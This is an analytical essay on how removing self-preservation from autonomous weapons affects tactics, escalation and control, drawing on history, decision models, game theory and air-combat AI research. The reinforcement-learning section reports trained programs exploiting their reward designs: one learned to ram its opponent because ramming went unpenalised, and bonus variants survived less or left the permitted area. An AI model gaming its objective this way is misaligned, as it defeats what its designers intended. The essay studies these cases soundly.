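# How removing self-preservation changes the tactics, escalation and control of autonomous weapons

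## What it means for a weapon to lack self-preservation

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon with nobody aboard, steered either by software or by a person at a distance. Armed forces now buy these systems in large numbers and expect to lose many of them. Some are autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. The software that steers them may give little or no weight to their return. Human fighters nearly always want to come home, and much of military training and command assumes that they do.

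The American bomber crews who attacked Germany in the Second World War show how the wish to survive affects tactics. Anti-aircraft fire, or flak, brought down about 66% of the 700 heavy bombers lost between June and August 1944, according to *Flak versus Heavy Bombers* (1946), an article in the Coast Artillery Journal. That November General James Doolittle, commander of the Eighth Air Force, ordered a study of how to cut the losses. Crews were then advised to route around the guns, fly as high as the task allowed, change course by at least 20° every twenty to forty seconds, and keep the straight run over the target short. Werrell's history of air defence, *Archie, Flak, AAA, SAM*, adds that airmen learned to make one pass and leave, and that flak made their bombing less accurate. Over Japan, where the flak was weaker, American B-29s switched from high-altitude attacks by day to attacks below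 10,000 feet at night. Their bombing improved greatly, and their losses fell from 4.3% to 3.2% of sorties.

Fear was only part of the reason pilots kept clear of the guns. Werrell also concludes from combat that it made little sense to pit an expensive aircraft and a highly trained pilot against a cheaper gun and its less trained crew. This reasoning doesn't depend on fear of death. Removing the pilot reduces the potential loss, but the aircraft is still at risk.

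Fear can also make people shoot too soon. *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* (2019) reports two experiments in which participants had to shoot if an opponent drew a gun and hold fire if the opponent drew a phone. Under threat of an electric shock they shot faster, and in the larger experiment they also shot more often at opponents holding phones. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) found less of this in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*. They had 79 soldiers tell friendly from enemy camouflage in virtual reality while wearing a belt that shocked them for mistakes. The threat of shock changed the timing of the soldiers' decisions and how sure they felt, but it did not make them worse at telling friend from foe or more inclined to shoot. However, the soldiers risked a shock for acting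 hastily as well as for hesitating, whereas the risk of being shot by an enemy penalizes only hesitation.

Police research comes closer to real danger. In one study covered by the review *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (2026), officers' shooting accuracy fell from 85.16% to 80.10% when they faced return fire. But *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of police cadets, cites earlier work finding that Norwegian officers in real confrontations tended to hold their fire until a threat became an actual attack. Allied gunners shot down many friendly aircraft in 1944, but Werrell attributes this to the difficulty of telling aircraft apart, and fear may or may not have contributed. Laboratory studies therefore give fair support to the idea that fear makes people quicker to shoot, but it is less certain that this happens in the field.

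In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that an armed robot need not have self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", so it can hold fire until it has confirmed its target. Arkin is right that such a robot can wait, but whether it does depends on what else its designers and commanders want from it. A robot that doesn't have to protect itself can equally well keep attacking under return fire.

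### Three senses that come apart

People who say a weapon has nothing to lose may mean that nobody is aboard, that its owner accepts its loss, or that its software gives no weight to its own loss. The third meaning concerns own-loss weight, which is how much a decision-maker, human or software, counts the loss of its own platform against what it may gain. These properties do not imply one another, as four weapons now in service or development show, but writers often assume that an uncrewed aircraft must be cheap and that a cheap aircraft must have reckless software.

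The MQ-9A Reaper is a large American surveillance and strike drone. Its crew flies it from the ground and won't die if it goes down, but they and the US Air Force still have good reason to want it back. By 13 August 2026, the United States had lost 45 Reapers in its war with Iran, about a quarter of the fleet, at $30 million to $50 million each (DefenseScoop, *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper*, 2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, the service's chief modernization officer, called the loss rate "concerning". Officials had already told senators in May, after about two dozen losses, that they wanted to buy as many replacements as they could (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper*).

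Still, the losses continued to mount after May. Hinote and Ryan, retired American and Australian generals, observe in *Empowering the Edge* that all uncrewed equipment, including Reapers, counts as more expendable than crewed equipment. An owner's acceptance of loss is a matter of degree, and an air force can risk far more in practice than it budgeted to lose.

The owner of a one-way attack drone accepts its loss at launch. The American LUCAS, which first saw combat in the same war, costs about $35,000, while advanced missiles can cost millions (Fortune, 2026). The drone still has to reach its target, however, and a LUCAS that air defences destroy on the way usually achieves little beyond drawing their fire. Software steering such a drone could sensibly route it around the defences while giving no weight to the loss of the drone itself. Evasion is therefore poor evidence that a weapon's software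 gives weight to survival for its own sake.

A guided missile also flies itself to destruction. Its steering software has no stake in the missile's survival, but its owner may be very cautious about firing it because missiles are slow to replace. The PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor that shoots down incoming missiles, takes at least 31 months to build, according to Defense One (2026). Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026) reported that the war consumed cruise missiles, interceptors and drones faster than industry could replace them. An army's strong interest in conserving its missiles leads it to ration them before launch, but cannot affect how a missile flies afterwards.

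The collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fight alongside crewed fighters under a pilot's direction, is the least settled of the four. Major General Scott Jobe, then a senior US Air Force planner, said in March 2023 that the service would build the jets for years of reuse and that commanders in the field would decide whether a particular task called for a one-way trip, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Command Planner*. He called the widespread assumption that the jets were meant to be thrown away "a common misconception". Klare (2025), in *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement*, gives an official estimate of $25 million to $30 million each, close to the price of the cheapest Reaper. General Atomics, which makes one of the two prototypes, prefers the term "attrition tolerant", according to FlightGlobal. By June 2026, however, Shephard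 Media's *USAF plans major CCA expansion with new suppliers and billions in funding* was describing the same family of aircraft as "attritable, affordable, risk-tolerant".

None of those labels determines how the software should behave. Two identical jets with the same price could run programs with quite different own-loss weights, and a commander might want a high weight during a patrol and a low one on the opening night of a war.

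### Expendable and attritable

The terms *expendable* and *attritable* describe an owner's attitude to losing a weapon. An expendable weapon makes one trip and isn't expected back, while an attritable one returns if it can but is cheap and replaceable enough that its owner accepts its loss. *Attritable* came into wider use in the mid-2010s through a US Air Force research project, the Low-Cost Attritable Strike Demonstration, and The War Zone's *'Affordable Mass' Concept Driving Air Force's New Advanced Drone Initiative* notes that its exact meaning has always been in flux.

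In May 2024 a House subcommittee said the Pentagon's use of the term "attritable" was "ambiguous" and asked for a briefing to define it, as DiNardo (2024) reported in *DOD tasked with defining use of 'attritable UAS'*. Two years later Giordano and Bitterman (2026), in *Addressing and Amending "Attritability" of Unmanned Vehicular Systems*, complained that the word still had no definition in statute, regulation or formal policy. Both work at the National Defense University, though they write in their own names. They worry that spending continues while the officials who write requirements, the managers who run programmes and the firms that design the aircraft each understand the word differently.

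Giordano and Bitterman would reserve "attritable" for systems meant to do their job and return when possible, whose loss is acceptable because industry can replace them as fast as combat uses them up. Their test is the speed of replacement more than the price. They also propose a scale of seven levels, meant to cover anything from munitions to capital ships:

| Level | Name | What the owner accepts |
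|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fully expendable | One use, with no expectation of recovery |
| 2 | Low-value expendable | Routine losses among systems bought in bulk |
| 3 | Medium expendable | Losses of more advanced systems, where speed of replacement matters most |
| 4 | Light attritable | Routine losses, with production that can surge quickly even under disruption |
| 5 | Core attritable | Losses that replacement can match at the pace of combat |
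| 6 | Heavy attritable | Losses of higher-value systems, only with strong mitigation |
| 7 | Sovereign imperative | No loss, because the asset is irreplaceable |

Assessors would place a system on the scale by scoring it from 1 to 7 on twelve weighted criteria, including materials, software update time, reusability, risk of capture and deterrent value. The scale is better than price alone, but its levels are not clearly separated. Losses are routine at both level 2 and level 4. A PAC-3 interceptor is used only once, like a level 1 system, but its slow production seems to put it at level 3. Giordano and Bitterman present the criteria as a first draft and leave the weights undecided, so two assessors could well score the same aircraft differently.

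Britain has a simpler official scheme. The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, published in March 2024, sorts uncrewed aircraft into three tiers. Tier 1, *disposable*, covers aircraft that will fly one mission or very few. Tier 2, *attritable*, covers aircraft that should survive the mission but whose loss is acceptable. Tier 3, *survivable*, covers aircraft of high or strategic value, whose loss would significantly affect how the force fights. The glossary gives "disposable" and "expendable" much the same meaning, a system for a single use, which is slightly stricter than Tier 1 because that tier also allows "very few" missions.

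The RAF took delivery of StormShroud, its first aircraft under the strategy, in May 2025, according to *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Tranche 2* (2025), a notice from the British defence procurement agency, DE&S. The RAF wants attritable aircraft to be a critical part of its combat force by 2030. Jennings (2026) reported in *RAF launches StormFighter CCA effort to become 'Europe's first sixth-generation air force'* that in July 2026 the government launched a programme for a collaborative combat aircraft called StormFighter.

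The American and British schemes both classify systems by how readily their owner can accept losing them. Neither measures the own-loss weight in a system's software. A Tier 1 drone might have elaborate software for surviving until it reaches its target, and a Tier 3 aircraft might have software that ignores danger, though buying such an aircraft would be unwise.

### Why a cheap airframe can be costly to lose

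The chart of the British tiers divides an aircraft's value into financial cost and "exploitation cost", presumably the harm done by what an enemy could learn from the wreck. LUCAS came from this kind of exploitation, since its makers reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed-136, as Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said, "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America" (EurAsian Times, 2026). Within a few years of Iran losing that cheap drone, American forces were firing drones derived from it at Iranian targets.

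The airframe may be the least secret part of a captured machine. Giordano and Bitterman list sensors, communications, software, mission data and electronic warfare equipment, any of which could show an enemy how a force gathers intelligence or plans to fight. This is a reason to leave the best equipment out of machines that are likely to be captured, but doing so makes them less useful.

Expendable weapons must also be replaced, and a low price helps little if production depends on scarce materials or a few specialised chips. Giordano and Bitterman put Ukraine's consumption of small drones at more than 10,000 a month in heavy fighting. At the price of a LUCAS, 10,000 drones a month would cost $350 million, and the 200,000 a month that they consider possible in a war with China would cost $7 billion, excluding storage, transport and software updates. The more expensive Reaper is also hard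 to replace. General Atomics no longer makes the MQ-9A, and The War Zone found that the air force's storage yard holds none. The planned successor has a target price of about $10 million, and the air force is giving up some survivability to reach it. That price excludes sensors and weapons, so losing an equipped aircraft will cost more.

### Where the software gets its aims

These costs affect a weapon's behaviour only if someone builds them in. A ground crew can take account of them without special instruction, but a simple missile follows steering rules that engineers wrote in advance. If those rules leave out survival, the missile's own-loss weight is zero.

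A program that learns by trial and error, such as the one that beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020, gets its aims from a reward function, a score that its designers define. The program practises, usually in simulation, and training makes the actions that raised the score more likely. It learns to avoid destruction if losing its aircraft lowers the score, but if only kills count, it learns to survive just to the extent that survival brings more kills.

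A designer who thinks of the aircraft as cheap may leave its loss out of the score. The program would then score a crash beside an enemy laboratory, where the enemy could study the wreckage, the same as a crash in deep water. It might also sacrifice a $10 million airframe to destroy a truck.

Removing self-preservation raises three questions. The first is how much it changes the way a weapon fights, including whether it goes closer, accepts worse odds or holds its fire for longer, and whether it wins more often as a result. The answer depends chiefly on own-loss weight. The second is how it affects escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Here the absence of a pilot and the owner's attitude to losing the machine matter more than the software. Losing a machine may give a government less reason to retaliate than losing a pilot would, but Giordano and Bitterman fear that governments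 will also send disposable machines into more places where someone may shoot at them. The third is whether commanders can restrain and recall weapons that won't turn back to protect themselves, especially with thousands in action at once.

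## What theory predicts when a weapon's own loss counts for less

The simple models below show which way a weapon's behaviour should shift when its own loss counts for less. They use averages over many similar encounters. All their numbers are illustrative, so the direction of each result matters more than its size.

### Pressing an attack

Suppose that a weapon can attack a target or break off, and that breaking off is safe but gains nothing. Let p be the chance that the attack destroys the target, V the value of the target, q the chance of losing the weapon, and C the own-loss weight. The attack gains pV on average and costs qC, so it pays when

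pV > qC

With V = 10, p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, the attack has an expected gain of 3 and an expected loss of 0.4C, so it is worthwhile only if C, the weight on the attacker's own loss, is below 7.5. A pilot who values coming home at 100 on this scale should break off, while a program with a weight of 5 should attack. If C is below 3, attacking is worthwhile even when the weapon is certain to be lost.

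Most targets allow more than one kind of attack. Suppose the aircraft could also approach slowly from behind, with a 0.2 chance of a kill and only a 0.1 chance of loss. The bolder attack is then the best choice only if C is below about 3.3. Between 3.3 and 20 the cautious attack is better, and above 20 the aircraft should retreat. A moderate cut in own-loss weight may therefore turn a retreat into a cautious attack rather than a bold one, which requires a much deeper cut.

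C covers only the weight that the decision-maker puts on the loss itself. A reusable aircraft that survives also has a continuation value, W, which is its worth for later tasks. The attack is then worthwhile when pV > q(C + W), so continuation value discourages risk in the same way as own-loss weight.

Suppose C is zero, and an aircraft that survives today will get five more chances to make the cautious attack. Together those chances are worth about 8.2, allowing for the risk of losing the aircraft along the way. That is above the break-even of 7.5, so if today's only choice is between the bold attack and going home, the aircraft should go home. If only four chances remained, they would be worth about 6.9, and it should attack. A commander near the end of a campaign therefore has less reason to save aircraft than one at the beginning. Quick replacement has a similar effect, because a new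 aircraft can take over the later tasks.

A one-way weapon has no later tasks. It may still do better to pass over a poor target while it has fuel to look for a good one. But once it has found the best target it is likely to get, it has no reason to save itself at C = 0, so any chance of a hit justifies the attack.

This model assumes that breaking off is safe, which is often wrong in air combat. A pilot who turns away from an oncoming fighter may give it an easy shot. If turning away carries the same 0.4 chance of loss as attacking, attacking is the better choice at any value of C, because only the extra risk counts. This applies particularly to a forward-quarter gun attack, in which a pilot fires at an opponent flying roughly towards them, with a high risk of collision. A human pilot who values survival highly might still choose one if the alternatives were just as dangerous.

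The model also treats p and q as fixed, although opponents adapt. An enemy who learns that a weapon never turns away can prepare an ambush or put out cheap decoys. Own-loss weight also isn't the only thing that holds people back. Arkin cites a study of the Korean War in which half the F-86 pilots never fired their guns. Some may have lacked an opportunity, but others may have been reluctant to kill. A program that attacks more often than human pilots do might lack this reluctance as well as having a lower own-loss weight.

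### Holding fire

Now suppose the weapon's sensors pick up a contact that could be hostile or innocent. It can fire at once or wait until it has identified the contact. Let h be the chance that the contact is hostile, M the harm of killing an innocent, and r the chance that a hostile contact destroys the weapon during the wait. Firing at once costs (1 − h)M on average, because the contact may be innocent. Waiting costs hrC, because the contact may be hostile and shoot first. Firing at once therefore pays only when

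hrC > (1 − h)M

With h = 0.3, r = 0.5 and M = 20, the expected loss is 14 from firing at once and 0.15C from waiting. The two are equal when C, the weight given to the shooter's own loss, is about 93. A crew that values its survival at 100 would therefore do better to shoot first. For a program with a C of 5, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.75. A low C therefore favours bolder attacks on known targets and more waiting before firing on unknown ones.

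Arkin uses this logic to argue that robots can risk holding their fire. His five other reasons to expect better conduct from robots, including better sensors and freedom from anger, don't depend on how much a robot's own loss counts.

*Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, reviews why soldiers misidentify targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. The paper cites research finding that stress, particularly from the threat of harm, damages judgement more than noise, heat, tiredness or time pressure do. This supports Arkin's argument, since a machine doesn't feel that stress.

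Other errors would remain. Trabucco and Heller describe a bias that makes gunners who expect to see the enemy more likely to take an unknown vehicle for an enemy one. In the model, this means overestimating h. If a gunner believes that h is 0.9 when it is really 0.3, the break-even own-loss weight falls from 93 to about 4.4, and even a program with an own-loss weight of 5 would fire at once if its software made the same mistake. Arkin partly attributes the cruiser USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 to the human tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs. A robot needn't share this tendency, but its software can be wrong about h for other reasons, such as poor training data.

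Arkin's argument is weakest where waiting puts more than the weapon at risk. An enemy may escape during the delay, or attack somebody else. Let s be the chance of this and L the resulting loss. Firing at once then pays when

h(rC + sL) > (1 − h)M

Suppose a drone is guarding a crewed ship and detects an unknown boat. If s is 0.5 and L is 100, the expected loss is 15 from waiting and 14 from firing at once, even at C = 0, where the drone's own loss counts for nothing. The people who sent the drone may therefore have good reason to program it to shoot first, because they could lose the ship. They could also set M too low. With M at 1 instead of 20, and no ship to protect, the break-even own-loss weight drops to about 4.7.

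So designers and commanders can value the mission too much to let a robot wait, and some evidence suggests that people in combat already put the mission ahead of restraint. Arkin reports a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office in which just under 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq said that their unit modified the rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom troops may use force, to accomplish the mission. The figure doesn't show how often those units fired too soon, or whether they were also protecting themselves. Arkin also lists pressure to produce a high body count among the causes of war crimes, and the people who set a weapon's parameters could easily come under the same pressure.

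However, the same survey linked the loss of a team member to more ethical violations. If machines took more of the losses, troops would have fewer comrades to avenge. Arkin hopes for robots that behave better than soldiers, "ideally without eroding mission performance". The model suggests this is possible when only the robot is at risk, and much harder when delay endangers other people or lets an important target escape.

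Waiting helps only if it improves identification. Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* that a robot would have to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. More time may not help if the software cannot interpret what the sensors record. Sparrow is more optimistic about restricted settings such as submarine warfare and air combat, where there are fewer civilians and targets are more distinctive.

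A robot could instead refer doubtful cases to a human. But Sparrow points out that this gives up two of the main military advantages of autonomous weapons, their speed and their ability to operate without a communications link. It also requires the robot to recognise which cases are doubtful. A robot that gives little weight to its own loss can risk waiting for an answer, which makes the lost speed somewhat less of a problem, but this doesn't restore a jammed link.

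Enemies can also exploit a weapon that waits before firing. Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) describes troops who signal surrender whenever an autonomous weapon is in a position to kill them, then resume fighting once it has moved on. This would be illegal, but a weapon that could not recognise the trick would be very vulnerable to it. Because such a weapon probably couldn't take prisoners, the troops would also lose little by surrendering to it. If this became common, armies might start to treat every surrender to a machine as false, which would endanger soldiers who meant it. The identification model leaves this out because it holds h fixed for each contact, whereas people change their behaviour once they know a weapon will wait.

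### The penalty for being shot down

In programs that learn from a reward function, the weight given to a weapon's own loss depends on numbers that the designers choose. Three recent air-combat papers show how widely these numbers can differ. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified simulation in which all aircraft stay at one altitude. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) simulates more realistic flight in three dimensions. Both papers train separate programs to fight and to evade, with a "commander" program that switches between them. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent used a similar set of specialised programs.

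In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (2024), Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a single program to chase an opponent, lock on and fire its only missile. The opponent flew straight, weaved or circled.

| Program | Reward for a kill | Penalty for own destruction | Kills needed to offset one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, fighting | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
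| Two dimensions, commander | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three dimensions, attacking | 1 to 10 | 5 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Three dimensions, commander | 1 to 5 | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| One missile, weaving or circling opponent | 800 | None | 0 |

In the two-dimensional work, Selmonaj and colleagues made the penalty for destruction outweigh the reward for a kill, so that a program wouldn't gain by trading its own aircraft for one opponent. In the three-dimensional work, the reward for a kill depended on the angle of attack: a kill from directly behind was worth twice as much as the program's own aircraft, but one from the worst angle was worth only a fifth as much. A designer can therefore discourage dangerous attacks without changing the penalty for being shot down.

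These numbers don't always reflect how bad an outcome is. The two-dimensional fighting program lost 5 points for leaving the map, more than twice the penalty for being shot down. Selmonaj and colleagues say they made this penalty large because leaving the map was rarer and might otherwise have had too little influence on training.

A penalty can also carry less weight if the program earns points elsewhere. The two-dimensional escape program normally received only penalties, including 2 points for destruction. Selmonaj and colleagues also tested variants that kept this penalty but added bonuses. One variant gave 0.1 points for each time step in which the opponents were more than 13 km away, so 20 such steps cancelled the penalty for destruction, and an episode could last 300. Programs with such bonuses survived for less time than those that received only penalties. When the bonus also depended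 on high speed, the aircraft left the permitted area more often.

The timing of a loss also affects how much it counts, because learning programs usually discount later rewards and penalties. In the two-dimensional work the discount was 5% per step, so an outcome fifty steps away counted for about 8% of its full value. Each episode also ended when one side had no aircraft left or time ran out, so the program had no later fights to save aircraft for. Only the penalty for losing aircraft could represent their value beyond the episode.

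Selmonaj and colleagues also tried penalizing an aircraft for being shot down by its own side, on top of the existing penalty for the aircraft that fired. This reduced friendly fire but led to notably more draws, which they interpret as greater caution. The result is modest evidence that penalties affect boldness in roughly the way the attack model predicts.

However, even the programs penalized heavily for being destroyed got into head-on exchanges. Most of the fighting program's remaining losses came when two aircraft flew straight at each other and fired at the same time. The attack model would predict this if turning away was also dangerous, but the program may instead have failed to learn a better option. In either case, a head-on attack is poor evidence that a program gives no weight to its own survival.

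The program that Li and colleagues trained had no penalty for its own destruction. They wanted it to use its missile, so they withheld the 800-point reward if it brought down the opponent by ramming. It still learned to ram as well as to shoot, probably because its score fell at every step in proportion to its distance from the opponent, so closing in always helped, and bringing the opponent down ended the episode and its running penalties. Withholding the reward made a missile hit much the better choice, and the finished program hit its target in at least 96% of tests. But ramming carried no penalty, so if the missile missed, nothing in the score discouraged the program from flying into the opponent.

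None of these papers is meant to describe a weapon ready for use, and engineers building a real one would probably add hard limits, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft. But the papers show that a program's own-loss weight is hard to judge from its penalty for destruction alone, because other rewards, the discount rate and the length of an episode also affect it.

### When states can fight at lower cost

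Governments also weigh losses, but they consider much more than the loss of the weapon. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) starts from the standard condition that a state is willing to fight if pv − c > 0, where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what is in dispute, and c is the cost of war. If p is 0.5 and v is 10, the state is willing to fight when war costs 4 but not when it costs 6.

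Autonomous weapons can lower c, the cost of fighting, by saving lives, money and political support at home. Sterbenz and Trager note that the United States lost no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015. They expect the largest change in minor disputes that governments previously left alone because fighting cost slightly too much. Sparrow likewise expects governments to use robotic weapons more aggressively in peacetime, which would make war more likely.

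But a state that sends drones still faces a high c if its enemy can bomb its cities, as Sterbenz and Trager emphasise. The drones may also be expensive, as the American Reaper losses over Iran show. The effect should therefore be greatest when a strong state confronts a weak one that can't do much damage in return.

The condition also leaves out how each side's choice depends on the other's. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Suppose a driver gains 1 point by holding course while the other swerves, loses 1 by swerving alone, and loses 10 in a crash. If neither can predict the other, the game is in balance when each holds course one time in ten, and they crash in 1% of meetings. If each loses only 2 points in a crash, each holds course half the time and they crash in 25% of meetings. If each loses less than 1 point, crashing is better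 than swerving alone, so both always hold course.

A driver in a game of chicken can also win by making himself unable to swerve. The strategist Herman Kahn's example was a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. A drone programmed to give no weight to its own loss could have the same advantage over a crewed fighter, whose pilot would be wise to get out of the way. But the tactic works only if the other driver sees the wheel go. A pilot can't see a drone's software, and the drone's owner could have changed it the night before. If both sides send drones that never swerve, neither gains an advantage and the drones collide.

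The Hawk–Dove game, which grew out of John Maynard Smith and George Price's work on animal conflict in the 1970s, has a similar structure. Two sides compete for a prize. A Hawk always fights for it, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk and has an even chance of getting the prize from another Dove. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser pays the cost of the fight. If that cost is higher than the value of the prize, the stable share of Hawks is the prize divided by the cost. If it is lower, everyone does best as a Hawk. For a prize worth 10, the results are:

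| Cost of losing a fight | Share of Hawks | Meetings that lead to a fight | Average gain for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 6% | 3.75 |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 4 |

At first, reducing the losses from a fight leaves both sides worse off, because fights become more common faster than they become less harmful. Once the loss is smaller than the value of the prize, both sides always fight, so further reductions help. A war in which cheap machines destroy only one another could fit the bottom row, with constant fighting and little harm. But if a clash between drones might spread to cities or crewed forces, the expected loss from a fight is much greater than the price of a drone, and governments that considered only that price would fight far too often.

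The table assumes that losses count for less on both sides. If they count for less than 10 on only one side, that side should always fight, and an opponent whose losses still count for more than 10 should give way. Weapons whose loss counts for little could therefore lead the opponent to submit when only one side has them, and lead to more fighting when both sides do.

Both games reduce a crisis to a choice between two moves. A government that loses a drone can also protest, shoot down a drone in return, or ignore the loss. The games don't predict which of these it will choose. Wargames and surveys are better suited to that question.

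### Risking lives as a signal

A government may be able to avoid a fight by convincing its opponent that it is willing to fight. But a state that would back down has good reason to make the same threats as one that wouldn't. Signalling theory holds that a threat is believable if making it involves a loss or risk that a bluffer wouldn't accept.

In a simple version, where fighting means a loss of c and wins the prize with probability p, a state that values the prize at less than c/p is unwilling to fight for it. Such a state could still gain almost c/p from a successful bluff, so a signal discourages all bluffers only if sending it means giving up about that much. With p = 0.8, the sender must give up 6.25 if the loss from war is 5, but only 2.5 if the loss is 2. Sterbenz and Trager also conclude from earlier models by the political scientist James Fearon that a state can give up less to send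 a convincing signal when it would lose less in a war.

In signalling theory, a state can show its resolve in two ways. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising its forces, which uses up resources whatever happens next. It can also tie its hands by making a public threat, which harms it only if it later backs down. A tripwire force, a small body of troops stationed where an invader would have to attack them, does some of both. The troops could not stop the invasion, but their deaths would create strong pressure at home to join the war. A tripwire made of drones would probably be much weaker, because few voters would demand war over the loss of machines.

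This suggests that uncrewed weapons are bad at showing resolve, since a state risks so little by sending them. But the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart (2014) challenged the assumption that costly signals are the most credible, and suggested that the less costly signals that drones make possible might become more effective than ground troops. In a passage quoted in Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015), she argued that the real test of resolve is "not initiating combat but sustaining it". Opponents of the United States used to count on public pressure to bring the troops home. Drones have no families to apply that pressure, so a threat to keep fighting with them is easier to believe.

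Suppose a government values its aim at 10. If it loses 2 a month by fighting, it has reason to commit to no more than five months. If it loses only 0.5 a month, it could commit to twenty. These lower losses make its threat to keep fighting credible, and an opponent who knew about them might give in at the start. The calculation assumes that the opponent has no cheap drones of its own. If it does, it can hold out too, and the war may last longer. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* likewise describes Zegart's claim as applying to threats against states and groups that don't have drones.

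Sterbenz and Trager accept much of Zegart's argument when a strong state faces a weak one. If the strong state moves autonomous weapons to the border, the target knows that it would lose little by using them. They think the argument largely fails against an equal. Sending cheap drones towards a nuclear power shows very little willingness to accept a nuclear war. Governments would still need to put people at risk to be believed, and willingness to risk lives would become an even stronger signal as machines took over more of the fighting.

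Even against a weak opponent, cheap weapons could make some forms of persuasion harder. Sterbenz and Trager argue that private diplomacy often convinces because a state that makes a demand risks provoking a hostile alliance or an attack. An overwhelmingly strong state risks little by making demands, so its demands reveal less about how much it cares. It may rely more on its reputation for carrying out threats, which gives it a reason to fight when it would otherwise have compromised. The weaker state may also fight to protect its own reputation.

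Coercion also depends on what happens to an opponent who gives in. Grieco and Hutto, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), conclude that armed drones are "poor instruments of coercion in counterterrorism". They argue that drones can do serious harm to a terrorist group, but make it harder to send clear and credible threats and to assure the group of restraint if it complies. The difficulty of assuring restraint is a serious problem for Zegart's argument about endurance, because a government that can keep up its strikes indefinitely at little expense also has little reason to stop them after the other side gives in. Grieco and Hutto's conclusion is about terrorist groups, and states may find it easier to make a deal, since they can negotiate openly and sign agreements. But a government using cheap drones would still have to convince its opponent that concessions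 would end the attacks.

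## The 2020 simulated dogfights: rules, programs and results

In August 2020 an AI program beat an experienced American fighter pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. It often won by flying straight at its opponent and firing, which training rules forbid human pilots to do in practice fights, for safety. The fights concluded the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held to prepare for a larger programme on AI in air combat. That programme later put software in control of a real F-16. In May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall called the software's dogfights against a human pilot "roughly an even fight", according to *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are 'Roughly an Even Fight'* (Hadley, 2024).

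DARPA chose eight teams, ranging from large defence contractors to a firm of four people, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, wrote practice opponents and ran the events, as DeMay, White and colleagues describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). At the first trial, in November 2019, the programs struggled even to fly. By the second, two months later, pilots thought the programs' manoeuvres looked much like the basic ones humans learn, according to Aviation Week's article *DARPA*.

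The final took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day, the teams' programs fought programs from APL, which ranged from one that flew straight and level like a cruise missile to one that had learned by fighting copies of itself. On the second day, the teams' programs fought each other. The best four entered a knockout on the third day, and the winner then fought the pilot.

### The simulator and its rules

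Every fight was between two identical aircraft. The final used a model of the F-16 in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, although DARPA (2019) had announced F-15Cs. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2023), by Pope, Ide and colleagues on the Lockheed Martin team, gives the fullest account of the rules. A program could move the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle fifty times a second. It also received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features.

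The aircraft had no gun in the usual sense. An invisible cone extended from each nose, reaching one degree to either side, and an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside the cone and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The programs therefore never had to decide when to pull a trigger. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500

and it was zero outside that range. Suppose that an undamaged aircraft has a health of 1. At 1,000 feet it loses 0.8 per second, so an opponent that keeps it in the cone destroys it in 1.25 seconds. At 2,500 feet it loses only 0.2 per second and lasts for five seconds.

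The formula made head-on passes very dangerous. Two aircraft closing at a combined 1,200 feet per second take about 2.1 seconds to go from 3,000 feet apart to 500. An aircraft that aims perfectly throughout does 1.04 of damage, just enough to destroy its opponent. At 1,500 feet per second it does 0.83, and the opponent survives. Three-quarters of the damage comes in the nearer half of the approach, so an aircraft that turns away early gives up most of the damage it could have done. But at 1,200 feet per second, an aircraft that holds its aim down to 500 feet has about 0.4 seconds left to avoid a collision.

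An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it went below 1,000 feet (the "hard deck"). If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. The simulator's score counted only the damage a program did to its opponent, so each team had to decide how much being hit should count in training. Each fight was separate, so surviving one gave an aircraft no benefit in the next.

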